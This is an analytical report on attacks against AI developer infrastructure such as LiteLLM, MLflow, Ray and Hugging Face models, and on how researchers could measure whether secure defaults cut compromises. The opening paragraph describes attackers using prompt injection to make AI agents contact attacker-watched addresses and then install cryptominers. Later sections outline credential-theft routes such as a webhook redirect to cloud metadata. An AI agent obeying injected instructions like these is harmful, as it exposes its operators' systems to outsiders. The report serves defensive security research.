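Some attackers used prompt injection against agents whose replies they couldn't see. Wiz didn't capture the prompts, but it thinks they told the agent to contact an address the attacker was watching. A connection would reveal that the agent could run commands. In the sessions that succeeded, the attackers then installed a miner. They couldn't have used an agent that had no command tool by default or couldn't make outside connections.

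Amazon's decoys recorded a similar campaign, in which attackers used an AI tool called ARTEX to look for API keys on LiteLLM and Dify, a platform for building AI applications. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* notes that little is known about any victims.

Comparing honeypot attack counts from different years can also be misleading. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* notes that honeypots for AI services are still scarce compared with those for traditional infrastructure. As companies set up more of them, the number of recorded attacks will rise even if attackers' behavior doesn't change.

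### Malicious models on Hugging Face

Counts of malicious models measure what people upload, and an uploaded model harms nobody until someone loads it. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported finding 91 malicious models in three months. By April 2025, Protect AI had flagged 51,700 models on Hugging Face as unsafe or suspicious. Most of the difference probably comes from what each group counted. Protect AI's scanner also flags harmless models, including some Keras models.

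Kellas and colleagues cite research that found the rate of malicious uploads rose fivefold from one year to the next. They also cite malicious files that collect details about the victim's computer, steal credentials or give the attacker remote control. But some uploads are tests by researchers, including the ones Digregorio and colleagues used to check Hugging Face's scanners.

Uploads of malicious models could rise even if fewer people were infected. If most people had PyTorch's restricted loader, a typical malicious pickle file would give them an error message, but the file would still be counted as a malicious model. To judge the new default, researchers would need to know how many people opened each malicious file, which PyTorch version and settings they used, and whether the file's code ran, but download counts don't include this information.

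A change in the file formats that attackers use could be an earlier sign that safer defaults are having an effect. Kellas and colleagues report that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle. They knew of no real attacks through ONNX or TensorFlow's SavedModel format, although some operations those formats permit could be abused in particular settings. If safe loading makes pickle less useful to attackers, more of them should try other formats. That shift would suggest that the default was hindering attackers, but it would also mean that some attacks had moved to other formats rather than stopped.

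### A year of rising attacks

Activity against AI infrastructure roughly doubled between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights*. Wiz gives no absolute numbers and describes attacks on AI tools as an emerging trend with "still a relatively low volume". It attributes some of the discoveries to the security industry's growing interest in AI, including its own. Its account of the increase includes newly found vulnerabilities and leaked credentials as well as attacks, so the number of victims may have grown at a different rate.

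The doubling is weak evidence for or against safer defaults. If the number of AI servers also doubled, the risk to each one may not have changed. The dates don't allow a before-and-after comparison either, because PyTorch's safe loading became the default before both half-years and Ray's first default tokens arrived after them.

For those six months, Wiz lists four security problems with LiteLLM: a hijacked release, a database flaw that attackers exploited, a chain of flaws that gave users more privileges than they should have had, and an authentication bypass. None of them depended on a missing or default key.

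In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) list nine companies running platforms for AI developers that disclosed break-ins in October 2026, including Lightning AI, Railway and Warp, and they added three more in early November. The victims reported these incidents themselves, which makes them much stronger evidence of harm than sessions on a decoy. But an unsafe default is only one of many possible causes, and the list doesn't link the break-ins to defaults.

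Read and McCarthy attribute the series to attacks carried out with AI agents. On 23 November, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) reported in *Agentic Attacks* "explosive growth" in successful attacks of this kind within three weeks. If they are right, the risk to an unprotected server can change greatly from one month to the next. Attacks could then have risen after a safer default was introduced in the autumn of 2026, even if the default prevented many of them.

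### How the attackers got in

In August, Microsoft (2026) described three compromises in enough detail to consider what a safer default might have changed. The attackers broke into LiteLLM, Kestra and RAGFlow, which finds relevant documents for a language model to use in its answers.

| System | Microsoft's view of how the attackers got in | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | probably combined a flaw that ran commands with one that got them past the login | stole keys, copied database records and prepared the machine for mining |
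| RAGFlow | through the exposed application, but the exact flaw is uncertain | captured model providers' keys as users entered them |
| Kestra | probably through a flaw that bypassed the login | read other containers' secrets and installed a miner |

Requiring a login by default would probably not have prevented the LiteLLM or Kestra break-ins, because the attackers seem to have bypassed a login. The LiteLLM attackers probably did this through a bug in Starlette, a web library that LiteLLM uses. Keeping the management pages off the public internet would have been more effective, since the attackers couldn't have reached the buggy code.

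Other defaults could have limited the damage. The Kestra installation had access to the Docker socket, which lets a program control the host's containers, and the attackers used it to read secrets from other containers. On LiteLLM, their program tried three tools in turn to send stolen keys out, in case one was missing or blocked. A firewall that allowed outgoing connections only to approved addresses, as Microsoft recommends, could have stopped all three.

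These cases can't show how often a login works. When a login turns an attacker away, Microsoft usually has nothing to investigate, so a collection of break-ins contains the protections that failed. The same limit applies to a case from 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) reports that an attacker hijacked a LiteLLM gateway to mine cryptocurrency. That machine also had permission to use Amazon's hosted models, so the attacker might have done more than steal computing time.

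MLflow is a clearer case of an unsafe default helping attackers. It supports webhooks, which send a message to a web address when something happens to a model. Its server can also send a test message and return the reply. SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* explains that the default server let anyone use its webhook functions without logging in.

An attacker could give MLflow a harmless-looking address and ask it to send a test message there. MLflow checked that address, but the attacker's site redirected the message to the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address where a cloud machine gets its credentials. According to MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), MLflow followed the redirect without checking the new address and returned the reply to the attacker. Version 3.15.0 fixed the flaw.

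MLflow's developers had added a protection against such requests in version 3.10.0, but attackers could bypass it, and the default server did not require a login. A login would still have kept strangers out, provided each installation had its own password instead of the one MLflow publishes.

The security company watchTowr said attackers began using the flaw within hours of it receiving a CVE identifier, and were stealing cloud credentials. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 19 August, two days after the CVE record appeared. Owners who relied on updates had very little time to install one, whereas a required login would have been in place before anyone found the flaw. SecurityWeek doesn't report the number of victims, so the size of the benefit is unknown even here.

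### How researchers could test Ray's new default

None of these figures compares the rate of compromise for one product before and after its default changed. Ray would be a good subject for such a study because researchers could start recording compromises before version 2.61 makes tokens the default for every cluster.

Researchers would need to know how many clusters ran each version of Ray and how many of those were compromised. Internet scans miss clusters behind firewalls and can't reliably show what has happened inside the others. A cloud provider, or a company whose security software runs on customers' machines, could record each cluster's version, whether token authentication was on, and whether an outsider had run a job. The researchers should decide before they start what counts as a compromise, including cases where an outsider's job installed a cryptocurrency miner but excluding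 scans and rejected requests.

They should compare clusters by version, including those whose owners turned tokens off. These owners may be careless in other ways, so leaving them out would make the default look better than it is in practice. Recording the token setting separately would let them estimate s, and the compromise rates with tokens on and off would give rough estimates of b and p.

People who upgrade quickly probably also have better firewalls, so the researchers could follow the same owners before and after they upgrade. They could also examine an earlier upgrade that left authentication off by default, such as the one from 2.57 to 2.58. If compromises fell just as much after that upgrade, tokens would not be the explanation.

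The study also needs a comparison product whose default stays the same, because attacks are increasing everywhere. The following rates are invented.

| Product | Clusters or servers compromised in the year before | In the year after |
|---|---|---|
| Ray | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Comparison product | 1.0% | 2.0% |

Ray's compromise rate rises by a fifth, from 2.0 to 2.4 percent, while the comparison product's rate doubles. If Ray's rate would also have doubled without the new default, reaching 4.0 percent, then the default prevented 40 percent of the compromises. Researchers can partly check that assumption by seeing whether the two products' rates moved together in the months before the change.

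Choosing a comparison product is difficult because attackers may switch to it when Ray becomes harder to attack. Ollama servers, for instance, often have GPUs that are useful for the same purposes as Ray's. If attackers left Ray for Ollama, Ray's new default would raise Ollama's rate, and the calculation would exaggerate the benefit. Using several comparison products, including some of little use to Ray's attackers, would be safer. Unprotected Ray honeypots would also help show whether attackers were still looking for Ray.

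The researchers could measure displacement directly by counting compromises by every route and in every product they can observe. If Ray had 500 fewer incidents than expected and other AI servers had 300 more, the net reduction would be about 200. Some attackers would move to systems outside the data, so this count could miss part of the displacement.

If attackers compromise 1 percent of clusters a year and tokens halve that rate, researchers would need about 4,700 clusters in each group of the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. They would need more if many of the clusters belonged to the same few companies, because one mistake could expose all of a company's clusters at once.

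A cloud provider that offers ready-made Ray clusters could run a stronger test by first turning tokens on by default for a random half of its new customers. The two halves would then be alike apart from the default. The other customers would be no worse off than they are now, but the provider should keep their delay to a few weeks while criminals are looking for open clusters. It should also track total compromises, in case attackers move from one half to the other.
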